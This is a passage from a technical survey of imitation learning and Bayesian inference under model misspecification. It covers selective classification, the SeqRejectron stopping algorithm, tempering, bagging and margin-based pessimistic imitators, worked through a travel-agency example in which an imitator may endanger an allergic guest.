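The proof does not assume that the best hypothesis is good. Suppose the four inputs in the earlier example are equally common. Then h2 has an error rate of 25%, and h1 and h3 have error rates of 75%. With few examples, the margin is wider than this 50-point gap, so the classifier keeps all three hypotheses. It abstains on inputs 1, 2 and 4, where h2 is right, and classifies only input 3, where h2 is wrong. Every classification it makes is wrong, but it is still pointwise-competitive. With δ = 0.05, this lasts until it has about 1,500 examples. After that it keeps only h2,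 classifies every input and gets a quarter of them wrong, which the guarantee also permits.

With more data, the classifier therefore matches the best hypothesis more closely, including its errors. Wiener and El-Yaniv show that for some classes, such as linear classifiers with inputs from a mixture of normal distributions, the share of inputs on which it abstains shrinks towards zero, under a condition on the noise. In Variant B, if the hypotheses can depend only on who the client is, the best one is to say yes every night. That differs from the agent's choice on 34% of nights, and the allergy accounts for only one of those 34 percentage points. A classifier that learned to match this hypothesis would recommend the dangerous food on every allergy night, whereas the Bayesian imitator did so on two nights in three.

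Abstaining this way can also reduce errors in practice. An exact search for the best hypothesis is too slow for many hypothesis classes, so Wiener and El-Yaniv used an approximation. For each new input, they refitted the classifier while forcing it to give the opposite answer there, and measured how much the training error rose. A small rise means the data only weakly support the classifier's answer, so it should abstain. They tested this on six sets of medical data, with 100 training examples and 500 repetitions, and compared it with the common method of abstaining near the boundary between the two classes. With linear classifiers, the new method made fewer errors for the same number of abstentions on five of the six sets, and the two methods were indistinguishable on the sixth. On one set, the common method's error rate never fell below 8%, however often it abstained, while the new method's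 fell steadily to zero.

The predictions were compared with the true labels, so the results are evidence about accuracy and not just about agreement with the best hypothesis. In a synthetic test, the error rate on the classified inputs even fell well below that of the best hypothesis, because the classifier abstained on many inputs where that hypothesis was unreliable. But the theory does not guarantee that the hypotheses will disagree on the inputs the best one gets wrong, and in the four-input example they disagree on exactly the inputs it gets right. The error rates are also averages over test data from the same source as the training data, so errors on a rare kind of input would barely affect them.

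This classifier gets a warning that the KWIK learner doesn't. Its training examples include input 3 with the correct label, so they show that even the best hypothesis is wrong a quarter of the time, always on that input. The rule doesn't use this information because, like a posterior, it only compares the hypotheses with one another. But if inputs repeat, a designer could notice that the errors on input 3 are too regular to be noise.

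## Selective imitation of an expert outside the policy class

The classifier of Wiener and El-Yaniv handles each input separately and assumes that new inputs come from the same source as its training examples. An imitator that acts many times in a row can't rely on either condition, because its actions affect the inputs it receives next and it may have to work in a place where the demonstrator never trained it. *Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) extends selective classification to this harder setting.

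Their learner starts with two sets of recordings of an expert. One set, from a training environment, shows both the situations and the expert's actions. The other, from the test environment where the learner will work, shows only the situations. For example, a company might have full steering data from its own cars in one city but only dashcam footage from another. The same action can have different consequences in the two environments, and Goel and colleagues put no limit on the difference.

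The learner uses these recordings to produce a policy and a rule for stopping partway through an episode. It should rarely stop in the training environment. In the test environment, its *regret* should be small, meaning that its total cost before stopping should not be much higher than the expert's would have been before the same rule stopped her.

### How the validators work

Suppose the travel agency opens an office in a second city. An episode is now a trip of ten dinners, and for each dinner the agent decides whether to recommend unfamiliar specialties. The learner has the agent's answers from the first city but only the requests from the second. Some dinners in the second city take place at street markets, which the first city doesn't have. One policy in the class is to recommend unfamiliar specialties at every dinner, and another is to recommend them except at markets. Both match every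 recorded answer, so the learner can't tell from the data which one describes the agent.

The algorithm, SeqRejectron, follows one of the matching policies, the *base policy*, and uses some of the others as *validators*. It stops as soon as any validator disagrees with the base policy, which here happens at the first market.

If every matching policy served as a validator, the program might stop almost everywhere, even in the first city. Goel and colleagues prove that a small random set is enough. Their argument starts with an opponent who picks a policy from some distribution and a learner who draws K validators from the same distribution. By symmetry, the chance that the opponent's policy disagrees with the base policy at an earlier dinner than every validator does is at most 1/(K + 1) on any given trip, or 10% for nine validators. The learner doesn't know the opponent's distribution, but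 the minimax theorem of game theory implies that some way of drawing validators achieves the same bound against every opponent.

If the agent's policy is in the class, the opponent could pick it. The validators therefore usually stop the program at or before the first dinner where its answer would differ from the agent's, even though the learner has no record of what she would say there.

The second-city recordings show the agent's trips, not the program's, but this gap doesn't matter for deterministic policies. The program and the agent act identically until the program first departs from what the agent would do, so up to that point they meet the same situations with the same probabilities.

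When the expert is in the class, the stopping rate and the regret both shrink roughly as √(ln|Π|/n), where |Π| is the number of policies and n is the number of episodes of each kind. A simpler method, which runs a separate selective classifier at each of the H steps of an episode, needs about H² times as much data. But the guarantee doesn't limit how often the program stops in the second city, so it may stop on every trip if every trip there includes a market. Goel and colleagues can bound this rate only when the expert meets similar situations in both environments.

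For experts who choose partly at random, the program keeps a running total for each validator instead of stopping at the first disagreement. At each step it adds the squared Hellinger distance between the base policy's action probabilities P and the validator's Q, which is 1 − Σ√(P(a)Q(a)), and it stops when any total exceeds a threshold. If the base policy chooses yes with probability 2/3 and a validator with probability 1/3, each dinner adds about 0.057, so a threshold of 0.5 stops the program at the ninth dinner. Keeping both the stopping rate and the regret below ε may require a number of labelled examples proportional to 1/ε³, compared with about 1/ε² for deterministic experts.

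Goel and colleagues tried this version on a simulated lunar lander, with no wind in training and a steady sideways wind in the test. They used 30 recordings of each kind and three validators, and repeated the experiment 20 times. With a well-chosen threshold, the program almost never stopped in the windless environment and reliably stopped in the windy one. They chose the validators with a heuristic, so the theorems don't directly cover the experiment. They also did not vary how well the policy class fitted the expert.

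### Misspecification over a whole episode

If no policy in the class matches the expert, perhaps none will fit all the training data, and the validators described so far may not exist. Goel and colleagues treat this case for deterministic policies and a deterministic expert. For each policy π they define

- d_M(π), the probability that π departs from the expert at least once in an episode of the training environment;
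- d_N(π), the same probability in the test environment;
- Δ, the smallest value of max(d_M(π), d_N(π)) that any policy in the class achieves.

The base policy is now the one that departs from the expert in the fewest training episodes. Any policy in the class can be a validator, but the procedure that draws the validators charges a penalty Λ for departures in the training data. Let m and n be the numbers of training and test episodes, C the highest possible cost of an episode, and Z = (K + 1) ln|Π| + ln(4/δ). Then, with probability at least 1 − δ over the data, and on average over the draw of validators,

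stopping rate ≤ (K + 1)Δ + 1/Λ + 2(K + 1)√(Z/2m)

regret ≤ C [Δ + ΛΔ + 1/K + 2Λ√(Z/2m) + √(Z/2n)].

The first Δ in the regret bound accounts for episodes in which the best policy in the class departs from the expert. The proof offers no protection in those episodes because it uses that policy in place of the expert. The term ΛΔ arises because the best policy may fit the training data slightly worse than the base policy, in which case the penalty makes validators similar to the best policy rarer. A larger Λ therefore reduces stopping but weakens the protection.

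To apply this to Variant B, we have to make the travel agent deterministic. Suppose that in both cities she says no on the 1% of nights when the guest with the allergy comes, and yes on all other nights. The class has two policies, "always yes" and "always no", which ignore the guest as before, and there are no markets. Over a trip of H dinners, "always yes" differs from the agent at least once with probability Δ = 1 − 0.99^H. With unlimited data and K = Λ, both bounds equal (K + 1)Δ + 1/K, with the regret bound expressed as a share of C. This is smallest when K is about 1/√Δ.

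| Dinners per trip | Δ | Best K = Λ | Bound on stopping and on regret | Trips with a dangerous recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10 | 21% | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 3 | 72% | 9.6% |
| 100 | 63% | – | none below 100% | 63% |

The last column follows from the rule for choosing validators. As long as Λ is at least 3, the penalty rules out "always no", so every validator outputs yes every night and the program never stops. The bounds are loose, but the program makes every error counted in Δ. SeqRejectron detects the markets, where policies in the class differ, but misses the allergy, which none of them takes into account.

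The bounds grow with the square root of Δ, and no choice of K and Λ brings both below 100% once Δ exceeds about 17%. With a 1% error rate per dinner, Δ passes that threshold at 19 dinners. Limited data weaken the bounds further. The next table gives the bounds for a class of 1,000 policies at 95% confidence, with K = Λ chosen to suit the amount of data.

| Episodes of each kind | Expert in the class: stopping, regret | Δ = 1%: stopping, regret |
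|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 4%, 15% | 44%, 43% |
| 10 million | 0.4%, 1.5% | 25%, 25% |
| Unlimited | 0, 0 | 21%, 21% |

Measuring misspecification over whole episodes prevents many ordinary nights from obscuring a rare error when episodes are long, unlike the average KL divergence, which hardly distinguished Variant A from Variant B. But Δ counts every departure equally. A policy that picks the other of two equally good restaurants once per trip has a d_M of 100%, much higher than that of a policy that endangers a guest on one trip in ten.

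### Could a user know Δ before deployment?

A user would need at least a rough idea of Δ to choose K and Λ. Someone who assumed single-dinner trips and set both to 10 would get a bound of 115% on the ten-dinner trips, which guarantees nothing.

The training data show how often each policy departs from the expert in the training environment, and Δ can't be smaller than the lowest of these rates. If even the lowest rate is high, the user knows that the guarantee is worthless. But these data alone can't show that the guarantee is good, because that requires d_N, which depends on the expert's actions in the test environment, and the learner doesn't have those.

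Sometimes the user can work them out. Suppose the guest comes on 10% of nights in the second city. The first-city records show that the agent refuses when he comes, and the second-city requests show how often he comes, so the user can calculate that "always yes" will depart from her on 65% of trips. SeqRejectron doesn't do this calculation. The user can do it only for situations that appear in both sets of recordings. If 30% of second-city trips include several markets, Δ could be as high as 30% if her answers there depend on something the class ignores, or zero if she treats all markets alike, and the recordings wouldn't show which. For a car, hardly any situation repeats exactly, so the user would learn very little this way.

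The user could also ask the agent to answer requests from a sample of second-city trips. If the sample had 300 trips and a policy matched her on all of them, its d_N would be below 1% with 95% confidence. These answers would be new expert data from the test environment, which the original setting rules out.

If the requests don't mention the guest, the agent's answers look random to the learner, and the theorem for deterministic experts doesn't apply. The recordings from the second city may also come from a different agent. Goel and colleagues prove the same kind of bound for that case, but Δ is then small only if a single policy matches the first agent in the first city and the second agent in the second city.

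### Learning from demonstrations alone

*Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) studies how much a wrong policy class increases the error of an imitator that only copies demonstrations, with no change of environment and no permission to stop. The error is the squared Hellinger distance between the learner's and the expert's distributions over whole episodes. Dividing it by the smallest such distance that any policy in the class achieves gives the learner's *approximation factor*. The usual method picks the policy that makes the recorded actions most likely. If the class contains the expert, this method's error need not grow with the episode length H. Otherwise the approximation factor can grow in proportion to H, and it can be infinite if some policies rule out actions that the expert takes.

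A version of the travel agency example shows how this happens. On 99% of trips, the agent says yes half the time. On the other 1%, a guest with an allergy comes to every dinner, and the agent always says no. The first model is right on ordinary trips but says yes 99% of the time on allergy trips. The second is right on allergy trips but says yes 60% of the time on ordinary ones. Per dinner, the first model loses 0.046 in average log-likelihood and the second only 0.020, so maximum likelihood picks the second. Over whole trips, the first model's squared Hellinger distance from the agent is about 0.01. The second model's distance is 0.05 for trips of 10 dinners and 0.39 for trips of 100, so the approximation factor rises from about 5 to about 39.

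In this example, the method with the larger approximation factor protects the guest. A learner that matched whole trips as closely as possible would choose the first model and recommend dangerous food on nearly every night of an allergy trip. So a small approximation factor is not evidence that a method is safe when the errors that matter are rare.

Rohatgi and colleagues show that a constant factor is possible in principle, but their method compares every pair of policies through a bounded function of their likelihoods, which is impractical for large classes. Any method that sums a separate loss for each step has a factor at least proportional to H in the worst case. This holds even for a learner that knows the expert's policy exactly, if it must choose its own policy from the class one step at a time. In the proof's example, the best policy's distance is only 2^(−H), so this lower bound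 may matter less when the mismatch is large. They also show, under a cryptographic assumption, that no efficient algorithm can keep the factor constant for one standard class of sequence models.

### Adding trials in the environment

In the setting Espinosa-Dice and colleagues study, the learner can't question the expert but can try out its own policies. Their algorithm alternates between looking for a reward function under which the expert does much better than the learner so far and improving the learner's policy for that reward. It starts the learner's trials from situations in the expert's recordings, so the learner needn't search the whole environment. They prove that this avoids the worst compounding of errors under a condition they call reward-agnostic policy completeness. Roughly, the policy class must contain policies that come close to the best possible improvement in the situations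 the expert visits, whatever the reward is. The class does not have to contain the expert's own policy.

The situations an expert reaches can be poor starting points for a learner that can't do what she does. A robot may be able to finish a backflip from the halfway point but not get there itself. The researchers therefore also start trials from situations that good policies in the class can reach. They take these situations from other recordings and find that including them improves the results.

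Trials can show which mistakes do the most harm, but only relative to the rewards the designers allow. In the original Variant B, with one dinner per episode and every reward between 0 and 1 allowed, a policy that says yes at rate p on all nights can fall short of the agent by at most 0.99 × |2/3 − p| + 0.01 × p. This maximum shortfall is smallest at p = 2/3, the rate the Bayesian imitator uses after it stops asking. If the designers knew that a dull dinner is at most a thousandth as bad as a dangerous one, the best choice would be p = 0. But they would have to know that in advance, and unless they have a simulator, the trials themselves could harm someone.

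### Asking the expert during training

In interactive imitation learning, the expert labels situations that the learner itself has reached. Li and Zhang (2024), in *Agnostic Interactive Imitation Learning*, study this without assuming that the expert is in the class. They build on a 2011 result by Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, which bounds the learner's extra cost per episode by

μH × (error rate of the best policy in the class + a term that shrinks with training).

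Here μ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes every action afterwards. Interaction is valuable when μ is small, for example when a driver can easily steer back into the lane. For the deterministic travel agent, the best policy that ignores the guest is wrong at 1% of dinners, so over ten dinners the bound can't fall below 0.1μ. If an allergic reaction ruins all the remaining dinners, μ can be as high as 10, and the bound allows an average of one ruined dinner per trip.

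Li and Zhang give an efficient algorithm that works for general policy classes, whereas earlier efficient algorithms for discrete actions worked for only a few classes. It trains an ensemble of policies on the expert's labels plus random extra examples. It needs samples that cover every situation the policies might reach. In continuous control tests, it did better than plain copying and DAgger, the standard interactive method.

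An omitted feature still causes error when the expert provides labels, but the user can detect the error from those labels. If training takes place in the environment where the learner will work, the user can count how often each policy disagrees with the expert there, which a user of SeqRejectron can't do.

In *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026) find a second benefit of interaction. Their algorithm, OVI, needs a class that contains the expert's value function, meaning the total reward to expect after each possible action if she takes over from there, but not one that contains her policy. If the travel agent chooses among equally good restaurants by habit, her policy may be complicated while her value function is simple, and the learner can do as well as she does without learning her habits. They also prove that demonstrations alone are not enough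 under this assumption, because the data required then grow with the number of situations or with the complexity of the class of possible expert policies.

In their experiments, the expert was a neural network 64 units wide and the learners used narrower ones. OVI did better than plain copying, DAgger and a non-interactive value-based method, and its gains were largest when the learner's network was much smaller than the expert's. OVI helps with mismatches that don't affect the outcome. Because the allergy affects the outcome, a class of value functions that ignores the guest doesn't contain the agent's value function either.

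### Asking the expert during deployment

The learners in Rohatgi et al., Espinosa-Dice et al., Li and Zhang, and Viano et al. all act without the expert once training ends. Querying the expert after training could do what further training can't, because it lets a policy outside the class choose the action. For example, the barrier that Rohatgi et al. found for step-by-step methods applies only to learners that must act on a policy from the class.

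Goel and colleagues analyse such a handover for experts who choose partly at random and whose policy is in the class. When the program stops, the expert takes over for the rest of the episode. The regret covers the whole episode, so it includes any trouble the program causes before the handover that the expert can't undo.

Handing over helps only if the program does it on the right trips. In the ten-dinner example with the deterministic agent, SeqRejectron never hands over a trip. If it handed over trips at random, it would have to give up about 90% of them to cut the share with a dangerous recommendation from 9.6% to 1%. Suppose instead that the designers drew the validators from a richer class than the base policy's, including one that outputs "no" when the guest comes. That validator would match all the agent's answers from the first city, so it would incur no penalty, and it would stop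 the program at the first dinner with the guest. The agent would then take over on 9.6% of trips, and the program would make no dangerous recommendations. In SeqRejectron, however, the validators and the base policy come from the same class.

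## Tempered and bagged posteriors

A validator that took the guest into account would have protected him, but building one requires someone to anticipate the guest. Statisticians have also developed remedies that make the posterior less certain without changing the model class. An imitator that uses one of these keeps rival models in its top set longer, so it keeps querying longer.

### Raising the likelihood to a power

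*Tempering* weakens the influence of the data by raising the likelihood to a power η between 0 and 1:

tempered weight ∝ prior weight × likelihood^η.

A power of 1 gives Bayes' rule, and a power of 0 leaves the prior unchanged. With a power of ½, each acceptance in the meeting example doubles the odds of the 80% model instead of quadrupling them, so reaching odds of 64 to 1 takes a lead of six acceptances instead of three.

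According to *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (Jewson, 2026), researchers mostly temper with powers below 1 to correct overconfidence. The learner in Kleijn and van der Vaart's example assumes a variance of 1 when the true variance is 9. A power of 1/9 makes its interval three times as wide and restores the 95% coverage. But the interval keeps the same centre, so tempering can't move the learner away from a closest model that is wrong. Jewson adds that, in general, no single power can correct the uncertainty about every parameter.

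The best power depends on the truth, which the learner doesn't know. SafeBayes, which Peter Grünwald proposed in 2012, estimates the best power from the data. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2014) describes the method. It tries a range of powers, from 1 down to 1/256 in the paper's main experiment. For each power, it goes through the data in order and computes, for each observation, the average log loss of a model drawn at random from the tempered posterior given the earlier observations. It picks the power with the smallest total loss.

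An ordinary Bayesian would average the models' predictions first and score that average. Suppose the odds between the manager's two models are even and she accepts. The averaged prediction is 0.5, with a loss of 0.69, while the models' separate losses of 0.22 and 1.61 average 0.92. The difference between the two scores is 0.22, and it shrinks to 0.01 when the odds are 64 to 1. SafeBayes therefore penalises a power if the posterior keeps dividing its weight between models that disagree.

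### The regression experiment

Grünwald and van Ommen tested SafeBayes on data that look easy. The outcome is 0.1 times the sum of four input variables, plus noise. A coin toss decides whether each data point is ordinary or has its outcome and all its inputs set to zero. The learner chooses among linear models with up to 50 inputs, and every model assumes that the noise is equally strong at every point. This is the only false assumption, because the models include the correct linear function.

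Ordinary Bayes did badly. Up to about 100 observations, its average squared error was about three times that of the best model, and it favoured models with far too many inputs. It eventually recovered, but more slowly when the models could have up to 100 inputs. It did very well when the noise was constant. SafeBayes needed about twice as many observations to reach a given error as it did with constant noise, which is reasonable when half the points carry little information. In a similar example with polynomials, SafeBayes chose a power of about 0.4.

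The journal version, Grünwald and van Ommen (2017), attributes the problem to *hypercompression*, in which the posterior puts its weight on models that are individually far from the truth but whose average is much closer to it. In the experiment, this average predicts the zeros very precisely, and the gain there outweighs its poor predictions elsewhere.

Here the learner should want the closest model, and tempering helps the learner find it. Grünwald's theorem shows that the SafeBayes posterior, averaged over the run, concentrates near the closest model if the ratios between the models' probabilities are bounded and the prior gives enough weight to models near it. In Variant B, where the agent never recommends unfamiliar specialties to the guest with the allergy, the closest model endangers him, so finding it more reliably doesn't help. In the supplementary material to their 2017 article,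 Grünwald and van Ommen acknowledge that neither SafeBayes nor tempering in general can handle some kinds of misspecification.

### A tempered imitator in Variant B

Neither Grünwald and van Ommen nor Cohen and colleagues combined tempering with the query rule, but we can calculate the effect for the travel agency. With a power of 0.1, doubling the odds of the 2/3 model over the 1/3 model takes a lead of ten yes answers instead of one. The 1/3 model therefore leaves the top set at a lead of 466 instead of 47. In Variant B, the lead grows by 0.32 per answer, so the queries stop after about 1,456 answers instead of 147.

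With two equally weighted models, tempering with a power of 1/10 has the same effect as keeping the ordinary posterior and lowering α from 10⁻¹⁴ to 10⁻¹⁴⁰. A fixed power slows the concentration that Berk's theorem describes, but the posterior still concentrates on the same models.

The imitator also makes errors during the delay. It faces about 4,370 decisions before it stops asking, about 44 of them on allergy nights. On about 15 of those nights it recommends the dangerous food without asking, and on another 15 it queries the agent and she refuses. These refusals are the main benefit of tempering, because with the ordinary posterior the record contains only one or two on average. If somebody later proposes a model that takes the guest into account, 15 refusals favour it over the 2/3 model by about 14 million to 1. Tempering would reduce those odds to about 5 to 1, but under the minimum rule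 the new model only needs a place in the top set.

If the power falls as the data accumulate, the imitator can keep querying. Suppose the power is 1 for the first 50 answers and 50/n after that, where n is the number of answers so far. The lead then grows as fast as the power falls, so the odds settle near 65,000 to 1, far too low to remove the 1/3 model. The imitator queries on a third of its decisions forever. But it would do the same if the 2/3 model were exactly right, and it still recommends the dangerous food on a third of allergy nights.

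If the power falls more slowly than 1/n, the queries still stop eventually. With a power of 1/√n, they stop after about 21,000 answers. *Statistical Guarantees for Data-driven Posterior Tempering* (Ray, Avella Medina and Rush, 2026) finds the same boundary for models with continuous parameters. Under standard conditions, the tempered posterior still narrows around the best-fitting parameters if the power falls more slowly than 1/n. If the power falls like 1/n, the posterior may keep a fixed width however much data arrive.

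### Can the data choose a power that reveals the problem?

Heavy tempering might be worth the extra queries if the imitator used it only when something was missing from its models. SafeBayes would not do this in Variant B. Its loss is lowest when it draws the 2/3 model as often as possible, and tempering gives more weight to the 1/3 model whenever the 2/3 model is ahead, which is nearly always. On average, the best power is therefore 1 (no tempering), so the imitator still stops querying after 147 answers.

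Grünwald and van Ommen use the same two models as the meeting program to show that SafeBayes can detect another kind of misspecification. If the manager accepts exactly half of all requests, the lead keeps returning to zero. Each return makes the odds even again and widens the gap between the two ways of scoring, until it is much larger than it should be if either model were right. In Variant B, the lead is at zero 3.1 times on average, counting the start, compared with 3.0 if the 2/3 model were right, so this signal is useless for detecting the allergy.

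Ray and colleagues tested methods for choosing the power when the model leaves out a relevant variable. In their simulations, the power chosen by SafeBayes settled at a constant. Bayesian cross-validation, which picks the power that best predicts each observation from the others, gave powers that fell roughly like 1/n. The model's fixed variance is a simpler explanation for this fall than the missing variable itself. Omitting the variable doubled the unexplained variance, but the model's variance was fixed at the original value, so only a wide posterior could make the predictions uncertain enough.

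Yes/no answers contain no such excess noise, because a 66% rate of yes fully determines their variance. Given a very long record, cross-validation would still temper, because 66% is slightly below 2/3. It would select a power of about 17.5/n, at which the average of the two models predicts 66%. For Variant A, the harmless case, where the agent says yes 60% of the time on every kind of night, it would select about 10/n, which is more tempering than in the dangerous case.

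Ray and colleagues also used real wage data on 28,155 American men. They compared a full model with versions that omitted ethnicity or the square of work experience. With every model, SafeBayes mostly chose powers close to 1 and Bayesian cross-validation chose the largest powers available, so neither method's powers indicated that a variable was missing.

Another way to choose the power is to simulate data from the fitted model and check whether they resemble the real data. *When can a posterior predictive check identify the learning rate?* (2026) shows that in a standard linear model with normally distributed noise, this check can't distinguish one power from another. The choice of power also affects predictions less when samples are large. *Bayesian inference for the learning rate in Generalised Bayesian inference* (2025) cites a proof that, for any fixed power, the predictions converge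 to those of the single best-fitting model as the sample grows.

### Averaging over resampled data

*Bagging* makes the posterior less certain by accounting for how much it would change with slightly different data. Given N observations, the learner draws M of them at random with replacement, so some appear several times and others not at all. It computes the posterior from this new dataset, repeats this many times, and averages the posteriors. Huggins and Miller (2020), in *Reproducible Model Selection Using Bagged Posteriors*, found that 100 resamples were usually enough.

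Bagging addresses a problem that biologists met when they reconstructed the family trees of species from genetic data. Bayesian methods gave particular trees spuriously high probabilities. Yang and Zhu (2018), in *Bayesian selection of misspecified models is overconfident*, trace this to comparing models that are all wrong. When two such models are nearly equally wrong, the posterior puts almost all its probability on one of them, though the data give no good reason to prefer either.

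Huggins and Miller prove a general version of this for independent observations. Suppose neither of two models is closer to the truth, and the difference between their log-likelihoods varies from one observation to the next. As N grows:

- The ordinary posterior weight of the first model goes to 0 or 1, each with probability one half.
- If M = N, the bagged weight has a uniform distribution between 0 and 1.
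- If M grows more slowly than N but faster than √N, the bagged weight converges to one half.

Under the second result, bagging can still divide the weight unevenly. The first model might get 15% on one dataset and 70% on another, but extreme values are rare.

Bagging also helps when one model is somewhat closer to the truth. Suppose the evidence for the better model averages twice its standard deviation. Huggins and Miller calculate that the ordinary posterior overwhelmingly favours the worse model in about 1 dataset out of 50. The bagged posterior gives the worse model more than 90% of the weight in only about 7 datasets out of 100,000. In their experiments, bagging made the results more stable when all the models were wrong and slightly too cautious when one was right.

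### Bagging and the query rule

In the exact tie between the 1/3 and 2/3 models, the ordinary imitator discards one of them at the first lead of 47, which takes 2,209 answers to arise on average. With bagging, the leads in resamples of those answers vary around 47 with a standard deviation of 47, so the trailing model comes out ahead in about one resample in six and keeps about 16% of the weight. The imitator therefore practically never stops querying. It says yes by itself a third of the time, and the demonstrator says yes on half of the queries, so the overall rate of yes is one half, the same as hers.

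In the near tie, where the agent says yes 51% of the time, bagging practically removes the 13% chance of ending up with the worse model, but the imitator needs roughly 145,000 answers before it stops asking.

In Variant B, one model is clearly closer, and bagging only delays the point at which the queries stop. The table gives the approximate number of answers before that point, again with α = 10⁻¹⁴. The bagged figures assume an average over every possible resample. With only 100 resamples and M = N, the queries in Variant B would stop after about 240 answers.

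| Posterior | 2/3 model correct | Variant B | Exact tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 141 | 147 | 2,209 |
| Power 0.1 | 1,400 | 1,460 | 217,000 |
| Power 1/√n | 19,500 | 21,000 | practically never |
| Power 50/n | practically never | practically never | practically never |
| Bagged, M = N | 505 | 550 | practically never |
| Bagged, M = N^0.75 | 4,000 | 4,500 | practically never |

Huggins and Miller suggest M = N^0.75 when the models are probably quite wrong and there are enough data. This makes the waiting time about eight times as long as with M = N, but whether or not anything is missing from the models. In every row, the values for the correct model and Variant B are nearly the same.

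Bagging also can't supply answers the imitator never requested. In the example with family and business dinners, resampling the recorded answers would reproduce the imbalance that made the wrong model seem closer.

Huggins and Miller offer a separate test for misspecification that compares the variance of the bagged posterior with that of the ordinary one. To apply it to the travel agency, the learner would fit a model in which the agent's rate of saying yes can take any value. If M = N and the model is right, the bagged variance should be twice the ordinary variance, because resampling adds as much variation as the posterior already had. The bagged variance is also twice the ordinary variance in Variant B, so the test detects no mismatch. A single rate of 66% describes the recorded answers perfectly if the model ignores which nights they came from.

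## Pessimistic imitators that guard against a set of demonstrators

Tempering and bagging change how fast the posterior moves. Designers can also leave the posterior alone and require more agreement among the models before the imitator acts. The minimum rule already limits the imitator to what every model in the top set allows, and several methods widen the range of demonstrators it guards against. None of the papers on these methods works through the travel agency example, so the figures for it below are new calculations based on Cohen and colleagues' published rule.

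### A smaller cutoff

The simplest change is to lower α, which admits more models. In Variant B, where a guest has an allergy, lowering α from 10⁻¹⁴ to 10⁻²⁸ only doubles the number of answers before the queries stop, and each further 1,000-fold reduction adds about 31 answers. For the record to contain an average of ten refusals because of the guest, α would have to be near 10⁻⁹⁶. Meanwhile, the imitator would still recommend the dangerous food on a third of the guest's visits.

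A smaller α improves safety more, though only for a while, when the class contains a safe model that fits badly. Suppose we replace the 1/3 model with a cautious one that gives "yes" a probability of 1/3 on ordinary nights and zero when the guest comes. As long as this model is in the top set, the imitator never says yes without querying on a guest night. The model drops out after about 160 answers with α = 10⁻¹⁴, and after about 315 with α = 10⁻²⁸. Keeping it for 12,000 decisions would require an α of about 10⁻³⁶⁰, and the imitator would query on a third of those decisions.

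### A margin around each model

Another approach is to assume that every model is slightly wrong. Around each model in the top set, take every distribution within a distance r of its prediction, and let the imitator act only on the probability that all of them grant. The distance is the *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. For a yes/no answer, this is just the difference between their probabilities of "yes". The imitator takes action a by itself with probability

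p(a) = min over the top set of max(0, π(a) − r),

and queries with whatever probability is left.

This rule can protect people even if no model is true. Suppose that at every step the demonstrator is within r of some model still in the top set. If that model gives an action probability π(a), she takes the action with probability at least π(a) − r, and the imitator's probability is no higher than that bound. So when the imitator acts alone, it is never more likely to take an action than she is, and it never takes an action that she would never take.

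In Variant A, where the agent says yes 60% of the time and the surviving model predicts 2/3, a margin of 0.07 is enough. The imitator then says yes by itself 59.7% of the time, says no 26.3% of the time, and queries the remaining 14%. The query rate never falls, because the margin doesn't depend on the data. If all four questions about a restaurant have the same mismatch and each gets its own margin, the imitator completes a recommendation alone with probability 0.86⁴, or 55%, and queries on the other 45%. Over the roughly 12,300 recommendations in the published simulation, that makes about 5,500 queries instead of 487. A single margin around the whole recommendation is worse. It has to be about 0.12, which is higher than the probability of each of 15 of the 16 possible combinations, so the imitator queries 92% of the time.

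The margin also doesn't bring the overall behaviour closer to the agent's. Counting the queries, the answer in Variant A is yes 68% of the time, compared with 66.7% without a margin, because taking seven points off each answer's probability removes a larger share of the rarer answer. A proportional margin works better. If the imitator takes a tenth off each probability, it says yes on its own 60% of the time and no 30% of the time, and queries on the other 10% of decisions. The overall rate of yes is then 66%.

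The protection also weakens over long histories. The query probability θ stays at 0.14 instead of going to zero, so an action can become up to 1 + θ times as likely at each decision, and these factors multiply. Over 100 decisions, their product can reach 1.14¹⁰⁰, or about 490,000. The protection against actions the demonstrator would never take doesn't weaken, because any multiple of zero is zero.

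All of this depends on the right model staying in the top set, and Bayes' rule can still remove it, as it did with the model that was safe for family dinners. Designers could instead judge each model by the best-fitting distribution within its margin. They would drop the model only when that distribution gives the recorded answers less than δ times the probability that the prior-weighted average of all the models gives them. If a distribution within a model's margin describes the demonstrator exactly, the chance of ever dropping that model is at most δ, whatever the prior weight w, by the same share-price argument that supports Theorem 2. In Variant A, with δ = 10⁻¹⁴, they would drop the 1/3 model after about 480 answers instead of 235.

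### When the error is concentrated

To cover the agent's behaviour on every night in Variant B, the margin must be 2/3, the size of the model's error on guest nights. With a margin that large, the imitator has zero probability of acting alone.

| Margin r | Decisions with a query | Guest nights with a dangerous recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 66.7% |
| 0.0067 | 1.3% | 66% |
| 0.07 | 14% | 60% |
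| 1/3 | 67% | 33% |
| 2/3 | 100% | 0% |

The second row uses the average distance between the agent and the model over all nights, which is a tenth of what it is in Variant A. Yet a margin of that size prevents only one dangerous recommendation in a hundred, so closeness on average doesn't make the imitator safe in each situation. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, raise the same problem with a common way of relaxing realizability in reinforcement learning, which is to add a penalty for the distance between the model and reality. The results typically require the model to be close to reality everywhere, but realistic approximations are often inaccurate outside particular regions.

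A margin of 2/3 on guest nights and zero on all other nights would solve the problem, but the imitator would have to query on 1% of nights. Varying the margin this way requires a hypothesis that is strict about some situations and leaves others open.

### Hypotheses that leave part of the world open

A *credal set* is a closed, convex set of probability distributions. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed infra-Bayesianism, which uses credal sets as its hypotheses. They give the example of a household robot. Fixed probabilities describe the robot's own movements fairly well, but people's behaviour, which may depend on what the robot did earlier, fits only a set of distributions.

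The learner judges each action by the worst distribution that its hypothesis allows. If hypothesis M assigns the set M(a) to action a, the value of the action is

f(a) = min over μ in M(a) of the expected reward under μ,

and the best action is the one with the highest such value.

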